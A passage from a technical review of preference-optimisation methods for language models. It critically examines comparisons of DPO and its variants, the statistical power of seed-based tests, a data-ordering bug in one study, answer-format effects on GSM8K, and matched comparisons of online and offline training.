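The paper concludes that the choice of score plays only a secondary role, but its own forward-KL results limit that claim. At 14B, the pairwise forward-KL loss averaged 28.4%, which is 4.4 points below DPO and lower than all four of the main pointwise losses. Replacing DPO's score with this one lowered performance more than switching from pairwise to pointwise did in any of the mathematics comparisons. The claim fits the scores in the eight main losses better, but even there only two losses use the odds, and on AlpacaEval 2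 at 8B one of them came first and the other last.

### Does prompt bias explain the gap?

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt bias, the average score that a model gives to all the responses to one prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair changes this average but not the ranking. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference, so it gives the model no direct reason to make such a shift. A pointwise loss usually does. For ASFT with a beta of 1, the slope of the loss when both scores rise together is

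$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

which is zero only when the two values of $\sigma$ add up to one. On this account, a pointwise loss uses some of the model's limited capacity to correct averages instead of learning to rank difficult pairs. A small model on a hard task cannot remove the bias anyway, and on an easy task the model has capacity to spare, so the gap should appear only in between. Gorbatovski and colleagues accordingly describe the pairwise advantage as strongest on tasks of medium difficulty.

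They tested the idea on artificial data. A tiny neural network scored pairs of responses to 2,000 artificial prompts, with each response represented by a single number. In one condition, they added 0.9 to both responses for about half the prompts. All the losses were equally accurate without this bias. When it was present, the pairwise losses did better if the network had three hidden units, but the families of losses were hard to distinguish with one unit and converged with more than four. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs, so chance is not a serious concern.

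The evidence that this explanation applies to language models is much weaker. In the trained 8B models, scores varied more between prompts under the pairwise losses, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B results were mixed. No experiment removed prompt bias from the preference data to see whether the gap closed. The researchers also didn't measure difficulty independently. They classed the 3B chat experiment as hard, the 8B experiment as intermediate and the summarisation task as easy after seeing where the gap appeared.

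The beta values give another reason to doubt that prompt bias matters for NCA. The artificial experiment fixed beta at 1, where the incentive to shift both scores is strong, but NCA's best beta on Llama 8B was 0.0003. At that value, if the log-probabilities of both responses rose by 100, the combined pull on their average would be only about 6% as strong as the push separating them. Prompt bias could matter for NCA only if the log-probabilities had moved by thousands.

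The paper's theory supports this. The paper proves that as beta approaches zero, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all align with DPO's. For SimPO, this ignores length normalisation, which gives a token in a short response more weight than one in a long response. NCA at a beta of 0.0003 should therefore behave much like DPO at a very low beta, giving every pair almost the same weight throughout training. DPO at its best beta of 0.003 gives a pair less weight once the gap reaches a few hundred. That difference could produce some of the advantage even if prompt bias plays no role, but the study did not test this.

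### How even was the search?

The grids imply the following numbers of training runs on Llama 8B. Learning rates are in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Loss | Runs | Best beta | Best learning rate | Mean AlpacaEval 2 score of the best three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 0.003 | 10 | 26.16 |
| IPO | 18 | 0.001 | 10 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | 7 | 1.0 | 6 | 26.99 |
| ORPO, modified | 24 | 0.5 | 5 | 25.67 |
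| APO-Zero | 28 | 0.003 | 3 | 22.52 |
| NCA | 36 | 0.0003 | 3 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 0.0003 | 3 | 22.75 |
| ASFT, modified | 24 | 0.1 | 7 | 20.26 |

The pointwise losses had 112 runs and the pairwise losses had 67, so extra chances at a lucky score cannot explain the pairwise lead. SimPO had the fewest runs because the researchers tested only one learning rate and kept the ratio of margin to beta at 0.5, following earlier recommendations. Its score is therefore the most likely to improve with more tuning.

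The learning-rate grid, which ran from 3 to 10, is a more serious weakness. DPO and IPO did best at the top of the grid and three of the four pointwise losses did best at the bottom, so either group might have improved outside it. On Mistral, six of the eight losses did best at the lowest rate. In the 14B mathematics experiment, NCA and Cal-DPO also used the lowest beta in their grids, while SimPO used the highest in its grid. A wider search could change the size of the gap between the families, though at 8B the pointwise scores would have to rise by about three points to overlap with the pairwise ones.

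Gorbatovski and colleagues chose settings using the same benchmark they report, AlpacaEval 2. Each score in their main results is the highest in that method's grid, so all of them are somewhat inflated. Averaging each method's best three settings reduces the role of luck. Every pairwise loss still beats every pointwise one by at least 2.9 points, but the order within the pairwise family changes. ORPO falls from first to last, behind DPO, because its second and third settings averaged only 24.4%. A developer who cannot run a full search may care more about these averages than about the peak scores. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues similarly argue in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that a grid search for the best method can be impractical for general practitioners, and they examine robustness to hyperparameters instead.

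The study trained each setting once. The four seeds in the mathematics experiments evidently repeat only the sampling of answers, since the untrained base models' scores also vary across seeds. Neighbouring settings offer a rough substitute for repeated runs, but differences between their scores combine the effect of the setting with training-seed noise. Five new runs of each of the eight best models would have taken 40 to 80 GPU-days at the quoted training times, compared with 651 for the whole project. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, by contrast, Li (2026) trained each of 20 DPO variants with five seeds.

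A single run per setting is not enough to rank DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. If retraining changes a score by one point (standard deviation) and evaluation adds an error of 0.8 points to a difference between scores, ORPO's 1.4-point lead over DPO has a 95% interval from −1.8 to 4.6. The result is therefore consistent with both equal performance and a four-point advantage for ORPO, and a claim of equality would need many more runs. The comparison between families is more reliable because each mean averages four models. Under the same assumption about retraining, training variation gives the 5.1-point gap between families an error of only 0.7 points.

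The paper sometimes treats overlapping confidence intervals as evidence of similarity, but scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If two independent scores have the same standard error $s$, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches $3.9s$, but the difference is significant at $2.8s$. When the scores come from the same prompts and have a correlation of 0.5, $2.0s$ is enough. For the 3B results on Arena-Hard, the paper describes the methods as statistically similar because their intervals overlap, yet all four pairwise losses outscored all four pointwise ones, and the paper's own permutation test gives its lowest possible p-value.

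### Which parts of a loss help?

Comparing whole losses leaves open which of their components helps. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, divided ten or so DPO variants into seven components and tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with different combinations:

| Component | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Length normalisation | Divides each response's score by its length |
| Link function | Replaces DPO's logistic curve, for example with IPO's square |
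| Margin | Requires the better response to lead by a fixed amount |
| Reference policy | Replaces or removes the SFT model as the reference |
| Contextual scaling | Varies beta from prompt to prompt |
| Rejection sampling | Changes which responses enter the training pairs |
| SFT loss | Adds imitation of the better response |

They judged four of the seven effective and combined three in their own loss: length normalisation, contextual scaling and a modified reference policy. Training with this loss raised the chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 51.7%. That gain is measured against the chat model before preference optimisation, not against DPO, and it includes the effect of other changes to the training settings. Meng and colleagues' DPO model reached 48.2% from the same chat model with well-ranked pairs, but they measured a different starting score for it,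 so the two results are not directly comparable.

The decomposition also explains why some newer losses score so similarly. Zhao and colleagues showed that when two responses have similar average log-probabilities, ORPO's preference term is close to SimPO's loss without a margin and with a beta of

$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1 - p(y_l)}$$

For the sky pair, this is 1.5. Multiplying it by the added beta of 0.5 that worked best on Llama 8B gives 0.75, close to SimPO's best beta of 1.0 in the same experiment. This makes ORPO and SimPO nearly the same loss, so their similar AlpacaEval 2 scores at 8B are unsurprising and should not count as two independent challenges to DPO.

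Zhao and colleagues found no benefit from adding a margin to DPO. With beta at its best value, the score fell steadily as the margin grew, and the margin did not help with length normalisation either. Yet it had mattered a good deal in SimPO on Mistral-Base. They explain the difference by treating SimPO's margin as a substitute for the missing reference model. Length-normalised DPO takes the trained model's gap between the better and worse responses and subtracts the reference model's gap, whereas SimPO subtracts a constant, as if the reference model favoured the better response by the same amount on every pair.

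In the sky pair, the two references favour different responses. The reference model's average log-probabilities per token are −1.2 for the better response and −1.0 for the worse, so it favours the worse one by 0.2. SimPO, with a beta of 2 and a margin of 1, assumes a preference of 0.5 for the better one. *RainbowPO* mixes the two references, and Zhao and colleagues found that this works better than using either alone.

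The two studies disagree about IPO. Zhao and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that DPO's logistic loss outperformed IPO's squared loss on AlpacaEval 2. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, IPO led DPO by 1.4 points at 8B and trailed it by 0.2 at 3B. These differences are small enough that they could be noise. The studies also started from different models, only one of which was already tuned for chat.

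A third comparison, *Insights into Alignment* by Saeidi and others (2025), covers 13 benchmarks but is less useful for ranking tuned losses. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, it tests fewer methods, at one model size and with a fixed beta. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiment, the best beta ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0, so no fixed value could have suited every loss.

The evidence on length normalisation is the most divided. Zhao and colleagues rank it among the useful components and report that it shortened DPO's answers at every beta they tried. In Meng and colleagues' earlier test, it helped DPO on Mistral-Base and hurt it on Mistral-Instruct. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not isolate its effect, since they normalised only SimPO, ORPO and ASFT, the three losses that originally had it. In their 8B experiment, SimPO and ORPO, the two normalised pairwise losses, averaged 0.5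 points more than DPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 more on Arena-Hard. But SimPO and ORPO also have no reference model, unlike DPO and IPO, so length normalisation may not be the cause.

These findings could be consistent if, as Meng and colleagues propose, the benefit of normalisation depends on how closely length and preference are linked in the training pairs. Testing this would require training DPO with and without normalisation on the same prompts, varying only the length difference between the better and worse responses.

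## Does any of twenty DPO variants win over repeated runs?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every loss but trained only once at each setting. Li instead ran 20 losses at fixed settings with five training seeds each, for 100 runs in all. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 2.5 for three passes over synthetic preference pairs for GSM8K, then scored each resulting model on GSM8K's test problems, which need no judge.

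DPO is one of the 20 losses, which leaves 19 comparisons with it. Eleven variants scored higher than DPO and eight scored lower. With a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0026 to count as significant, and only SimPO's was, because SimPO did much worse. These are ten of the 20 results:

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
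| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

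According to the documentation of oxRL, Li's code library, DPO-Positive stops the better response's probability from falling. (It is often shortened to DPOP, as is Sun's method, but they are different methods.) SPPO is a self-play method, and BetaDPO adjusts beta during training.

Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that researchers have focused on the wrong part of the problem. The advice to practitioners is reasonable for someone choosing between these losses at these settings. But the criticism of researchers needs evidence that the losses are nearly equal, and five seeds are too few to show that.

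### What five seeds could have found

The figures in Li's study contradict its claim that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.0 point. If a variant is as noisy as DPO, which has a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the difference between two five-run means has a standard error of 1.44 points, which is larger than the gain itself.

At the corrected threshold, a t-test with eight degrees of freedom requires a gap of 4.30 standard errors, or 6.2 points. The true gain must be 5.38 standard errors, or 7.7 points, for an 80% chance of observing a gap that large. A true gain of 5 points would pass the test about a third of the time, and a true gain of 1 point less than 1% of the time.

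Li equates the 1.0 point with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, but given DPO's spread, 0.8 standard deviations is 1.8 points. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes about 26 runs per method, even without the correction.

ORPO's scores varied less than DPO's, and Li's p-value evidently comes from a t-test that allows for unequal variances. After correction for 19 comparisons, the interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about −2 to 10 points. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage and with a larger one than most papers on new losses claim. Showing that a variant is within one point of DPO would take almost 90 runs of each.

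More runs would have been cheap. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, or 90 dollars at Li's assumed price of 3 dollars an hour. Extra DPO runs are the best value because DPO appears in all 19 comparisons. With 25 DPO runs instead of five, the smallest detectable gain would fall from 7.7 to about 4.7 points for a variant with the same spread. The 20 extra runs would have cost less than 40 dollars, including evaluation.

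### Seeds that did not change the training

Li also compared a smaller set of methods at several model sizes, where changing the seed at first had almost no effect. At 1.5B, DPO scored 51.18% with each of three seeds.

The cause was the fixed order of the data. Li's code used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles a dataset and divides it among processors. As PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* documents, its shuffling seed is 0 unless the programmer sets another. Li's code never passed the training seed to the sampler, so every run saw the examples in the same order. Full fine-tuning from a downloaded model has no random starting weights either, and the remaining calculations were deterministic, so the runs with three different seeds produced identical models.

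Li found the fault, described it openly and retrained five methods at 1.5B with seeds that worked:

| Method | Original score | Three repaired runs | Mean of repaired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

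The ranking of the five methods did not change. But DPO and SimPO had scored higher originally than in any of their repaired runs, so the one order that every original run shared happened to favour them. Their original standard deviations were zero, even though the scores were off by 2 points for DPO and almost 5 for SimPO.

Li repeated fewer runs at other model sizes. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and the other methods have one score each. Li writes that SimPO stays below the starting model at 3B regardless of seed, but the results list only one SimPO seed, with the same score as the original run. Li did not repeat the 7B experiments, where each method's two seeds gave identical scores, so every 7B result is in effect one training run.

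The fault may also have affected the 20-loss sweep. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values across all five seeds, and attributes this to the same sampler behaviour. If those runs produced identical models, their accuracy should be identical too, because the models always output the most likely token. Yet accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for all 20 losses. These results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear what the published standard deviations measure.

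The three repaired DPO runs provide a partial check. Their standard deviation is 0.75 points (Li gives 0.61, from a formula that understates the spread in small samples). If 0.75 were the true standard deviation for every method, five runs would be enough to detect a gain of 2.5 points at the corrected threshold, which is much smaller than 7.7 points but still larger than 1.0.

### SFT beat DPO, and ORPO came close to SFT

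Li's size comparison includes SFT on the same data, a baseline that most earlier tables lacked. At 1.5B parameters, SFT beat every offline preference method. In the repaired runs, SFT's mean score is 5.3 points above DPO's. A t-test on the six scores gives a p-value of about 0.001, although each method has only three runs.

ORPO's loss contains an SFT term, which may explain why its mean was within half a point of SFT's. DPO-Positive, which came second, has no SFT term but also discourages the model from making the better response less likely. DPO has no term that does this, so its loss can fall while both responses become less likely. This could hurt its performance in mathematics, where a wrong solution may differ from the right one by a few tokens.

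The GSM8K scores that Meng and colleagues published in 2024 show a similar pattern. Of their nine preference losses, the four that include an SFT term (ORPO, CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF) had the highest scores in both Llama 3 set-ups. On Llama-3-Base, ORPO scored 50.0% and DPO 38.7%. On the ready-made Mistral model, however, DPO led ORPO by 40.3% to 36.9%. Another limitation is that all these models trained on chat data rather than mathematics.

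Given this background, ORPO's lead is more credible than the corrected test suggests. If a researcher had chosen in advance to test only ORPO, the significance threshold would have been 0.05, and ORPO's p-value of 0.013 would have met it. The correction is right for a search through 19 variants with no prior expectation about any of them.

### SimPO at a twentieth of its usual beta

The only significant result in the sweep is SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points. The repaired runs reproduced it, with a gap of 10.4 points, so unlucky seeds did not cause it. The settings are a more likely cause. Li trained SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5.

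At a beta of 0.1, the better response meets a margin of 0.5 only if its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the worse response's, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable, on a geometric average. At a beta of 2, a difference of 0.25 is enough.

The low beta also keeps the loss pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair's weight in the update is, apart from a constant factor,

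$$\sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)]\big)$$

For a tied pair like the sky example, the weight is 0.62 at either beta. Once the average for the preferred response is higher by 1 per token, the weight falls to 0.18 at a beta of 2, but only to 0.60 at a beta of 0.1. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the model drifts, so training can keep widening the gap between the two responses for all three passes over the data.

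Li says that the sweep uses each method's published default settings. For SimPO, all three main settings match the defaults in Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, a page in the documentation for the widely used TRL library, which lists a beta of 0.1, a margin of 0.5 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The trainer uses the same beta setting for CPO, which multiplies it by a sum over tokens rather than an average, and 0.1 is a much more common value for that method. PyTorch's own SimPO loss has a default beta of 2.0, 20 times higher, and its documentation gives 2.0 to 2.5 as the typical range.

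Tuned comparisons suggest a smaller deficit for SimPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it trailed DPO by about 1.3 points at both model sizes. But Li's settings may not explain the whole deficit. With recommended betas and chat data, Meng and colleagues' SimPO models scored 5.1 and 7.1 points below DPO on GSM8K in two set-ups, and less than a point above it in the other two. Li's results show that SimPO does badly on this model with these settings. A rerun at a beta of 2 would show how much of the deficit comes from the loss function, and would take about 15 minutes per seed.

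### Li's defence of default settings

Li gives three reasons for not tuning the variants. Practitioners often run methods at their defaults, so the comparison reflects realistic use. Tuning each of the 20 losses separately would multiply the number of runs. Li also thinks tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion, because no variant won and the top-ranked one had an effect size above 2.

The first reason is sound if the conclusion is also about default settings, since a developer who will not tune anything gains little from a variant that needs careful tuning to beat untuned DPO. DPO itself ran at its default beta of 0.1, well above the best values in several of the searches described earlier, so the variants were not compared with an unusually well-tuned baseline.

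The argument about compute is weaker, because a run takes 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU. Trying ten settings once for each of the 20 losses would take 200 runs, or about 60 GPU-hours.

The last argument supports the opposite conclusion. ORPO's effect size of 2.48 is very large, a lead of about two and a half standard deviations. It narrowly missed the strict significance threshold because there were five seeds and 19 comparisons. Tuning or a few more runs could make such a lead significant.

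The choice of task also limits what the sweep can show about some variants. cDPO and RobustDPO, which finished about one point above DPO, are designed for preference data with wrong labels or outliers. If the synthetic pairs contain few of either, those methods had little to correct.

### Why SimPO goes from last to first

In the size comparison, SimPO with the same beta came last of the five offline methods at 1.5B and first at 7B. Li presents this as a complete inversion of the ranking and warns that results from small models do not predict those at 7B. The inversion depends heavily on how GSM8K answers are read.

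Strict matching accepts a number only if it follows the answer marker that the dataset uses. Flexible extraction takes the last number in the response, wherever it stands. Li's headline scores are strict:

| Method | 1.5B, strict (repaired runs) | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
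| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

With flexible extraction, DPO ranks first at 7B and SimPO ranks last among the preference methods. SimPO trails DPO by 4.0 points with flexible extraction but leads it by 2.0 with strict extraction. The test has 1,319 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

Li attributes the inversion to format, arguing that a 7B model can already solve most of the problems, so the methods differ in whether the answer appears in the required form, and that models trained with losses that have no reference model learn this form more readily. This fits the strict scores but does not explain why SimPO's flexible score is 4.9 points lower than its strict one. The most likely reason is that the model often gave a correct, well-formatted answer and then kept writing, so that the last number in the response was a different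 one. A developer would probably consider this extra writing a fault.

Format matters even more at 3B, where the scoring rule determines whether training appears to help at all. SFT raised the starting model's score from 10.7% to 18.0% with strict matching but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% with flexible extraction. DPO and SimPO scored lower still with flexible extraction, at 42.9% and 40.6%. At 1.5B, the two scores for each of the five methods differ by no more than 1.4 points, so format probably did not decide their order.

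The training method also changed with size, from updating all the weights in the main comparison at smaller sizes to using LoRA adapters at 7B. Li tested the effect of this change by training three methods both ways at 3B, and concludes that size rather than the adapters caused the inversion. The 3B tests were also single runs, scored under conditions where format affects the result more than anything else does. The learning rate stayed at 10⁻⁶ throughout, although developers usually use a higher one for adapters, and SFT improved the 7B model by only 0.6 points.

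### Small spreads on tests outside the training data

On GSM8K, the best and worst methods in the size comparison were 19.3 points apart among 1.5B-parameter models. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems that the models had not trained on, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, from 26.50% to 27.04%. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

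The 19.3-point spread on GSM8K overstates how much the offline losses differ, because the top method is online and SimPO is at the bottom. DPO, IPO and KTO are within 3.2 points of each other. On MATH, the 0.54-point difference is 27 problems out of 5,000, which is less than the standard error of a single score. SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH is therefore not evidence that the methods rank differently there.

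After training on GSM8K, every method's average on three tests of general reasoning stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The spread between methods was small because training barely changed the scores. Training on broader data can produce larger differences. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Base models on general chat data, and the models' scores on GSM8K, which was not their training task, ranged from 22.7% for IPO to 50.0% for ORPO.

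### Is the choice of loss worth about one point?

Li ranks developers' decisions by their effect on accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for online versus offline training and 1 for the loss function. The figure for the loss function is too low, given Li's own results. At 7B, the gap between the best and worst of the four preference methods is 5.6 points with strict matching and 4.0 with flexible extraction. In the 1.5B sweep, the median absolute difference between a variant and DPO is 2.4 points.

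Some of that 2.4 is seed noise, which we can remove by comparing variances. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest scorers, the means of the other 18 losses have a variance of 5.8. If those losses were all equally good, the published spreads between seeds would produce a variance of only about 1.1. Subtracting that leaves about 4.7, which implies that the true means differ with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. This estimate is too high if some of the seeds did not vary the training, because the published spreads then understate the noise.

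The sweep contains better evidence that the losses differ than that they are the same. It did not show that any one of them is better than DPO, but this does not make them equivalent, because DPO ranks in the middle and the noise in its five runs affects every comparison with it. The differences may also reflect how well each loss's defaults suit this task rather than the losses themselves.

Model size still matters far more than the choice of loss, and correcting the last figure from 1 point to 2 or even 5 would not change the order of Li's list. But the 50 points come from replacing a half-billion-parameter model with one 14 times as large, which costs more every time it runs. A developer who has already chosen a model size can change the loss at no extra cost.

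### The precedent from image generation

Li compares the result with a study of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. Researchers had proposed many new losses for GANs too. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) found that most models could reach similar scores with enough hyperparameter tuning and random restarts. It found no evidence that any tested algorithm consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN, an early version of the method.

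The parallel is limited because the two studies held different things fixed. Lucic and colleagues searched widely over hyperparameters for each method and saw the differences shrink, which led them to suspect that larger computing and tuning budgets explained many reported improvements. Li did no such search for the variants, so we cannot tell from the sweep whether tuning would close the gaps between them or open new ones. The tuned comparison of preference optimisation methods by Gorbatovski and colleagues is closer in design to the GAN study, and some differences remained after tuning.

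## Do online methods beat DPO when data and compute are matched?

The offline losses compared so far train the model on responses collected before training starts. Online methods have the model write new responses throughout training and use their scores to update it. In the comparison that comes closest to holding everything else equal, online training beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points on chat benchmarks and by 3 to 5 points on mathematics tests. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO in that comparison, so the advantage seems to come from fresh responses rather than a better loss.

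### How online training works

At each step of online training, the model being trained answers a batch of prompts, a scorer rates the answers, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. For chat, the scorer is usually a reward model trained on preference pairs. For mathematics or code, it can be a program that checks the final answer or runs tests.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network alongside the language model to predict the reward that a half-finished response will earn. The difference between the actual and predicted rewards, called the advantage, determines how much each token's probability rises or falls. PPO also limits each update to keep the model from changing too fast.

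GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces the second network with an average. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and in the simplest version a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.75 and that of each wrong answer is −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

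Online DPO also samples several responses. It pairs a good one with a bad one, usually the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring, and applies the ordinary DPO loss. With two responses per prompt and rewards of 1 and 0, its updates closely resemble GRPO's. Leaving out GRPO's penalty for drift, the two updates are

$$\text{GRPO: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big], \qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

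Both push in the same direction. The difference is that DPO's weight shrinks as the gap $h$ grows, while GRPO's stays the same.

### What "matched" can mean

Researchers can hold several things equal in such a comparison, and each choice leaves something else unequal:

| Held equal | What still differs |
|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | The online method also learns from its own scored responses |
| Number of updates | The online run takes much longer, because it must generate text |
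| Calls to the scorer | The offline method can reuse each scored response many times |
| Computing time | The offline method can make more updates or try more settings |
| Tuning trials | Each online trial costs several times as much |

Online methods use most of their computing time to generate responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took more than 95% of the training time in its PPO runs. An offline run lasting the same time could therefore make roughly 20 times as many updates, but on a fixed dataset most would repeat pairs the model had already learned. Matching computing time is fairer if the offline method can use the extra time for tuning or for training on more pairs.

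Whether online methods beat offline DPO can also depend on the size of the shared budget. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO for protein models, with five seeds and equal numbers of calls to the scorer. The difference was negligible at 100 calls. At 1,000 calls, online DPO reached a structural similarity score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Language models may behave differently, but a comparison at only one budget could miss a similar pattern in them.

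### The 2024 comparisons of PPO and DPO

Two studies from 2024 found PPO ahead of DPO, by very different amounts. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported the larger differences, on competitive programming. After training on the CodeContests dataset, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 22.4% of the test problems with PPO and none with DPO, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model. The DPO run failed outright, producing meaningless code, so it is weak evidence about DPO in general.

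On APPS, another set of programming problems, they compared PPO with iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own answers, labelled by test cases. The scores are the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

| Training of Code Llama 34B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, small batches | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1% |
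| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

PPO went from trailing iterative DPO by 16 points to leading it by 10 after Xu and colleagues improved their PPO setup. They tuned DPO much less, using one learning rate, varying the batch size, and testing three betas separately on a smaller model. They trained PPO for 16 passes over the programming data and kept the best checkpoint, but stopped DPO after one pass because its performance was getting worse. Their results show that PPO can work well on hard programming tasks, but not how well DPO would have done with comparable effort.

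The evidence on chat is weaker. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. A sign test without the ties gives a p-value of about 0.2. Human raters favoured PPO by 45 to 29 (p ≈ 0.08). On a reward model not used in training, DPO scored 0.61, iterative DPO 0.68 and PPO 0.72, so training DPO on fresh responses closed about 60% of the gap without changing the loss.

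Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller lead. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO as for PPO's reward model. The scores average six categories of benchmark:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
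| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. If each method were equally likely to win and the results were independent, PPO would win all five by chance one time in 32. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 from the SFT model's 91.8. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

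PPO's lead over DPO becomes doubtful when training time is considered. DPO took 9 hours on UltraFeedback, while PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train its reward model. Ivison and colleagues also tested a faster version of PPO that generates responses in batches eight times as large. It took 12 hours instead of 60 and scored 61.1, against DPO's 61.0. The slower PPO run in that test scored 61.7, but a model with the same set-up scored 62.2 in the main comparison. This unexplained difference of 0.5 points is large relative to PPO's average lead of 0.7.

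Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average score by only 0.6 points, though accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. When PPO used prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best model reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training. Offline DPO cannot use such unlabelled prompts unless someone first collects and ranks responses to them.

### Changing only how fresh the responses are

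PPO and offline DPO differ in both loss and data, so neither study could fully separate the effects of the two differences. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's loss and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the responses. Online DPO updates the copy after every training step, semi-online DPO updates it every few steps, and offline DPO never updates it, so all the responses come from the starting model.

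All versions started from the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, with the same source of prompts and the same scorer for each task. A reward model scored chat responses, and an answer checker scored mathematics. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and scores for Arena-Hard, each with two judges:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
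|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beats offline DPO in every column, but its lead on Arena-Hard falls from 23 points to 12 when GPT-4o replaces GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The ranking of online DPO and GRPO on that benchmark also changes with the judge. Their updates are similar, so it is unsurprising that neither loss is consistently better.

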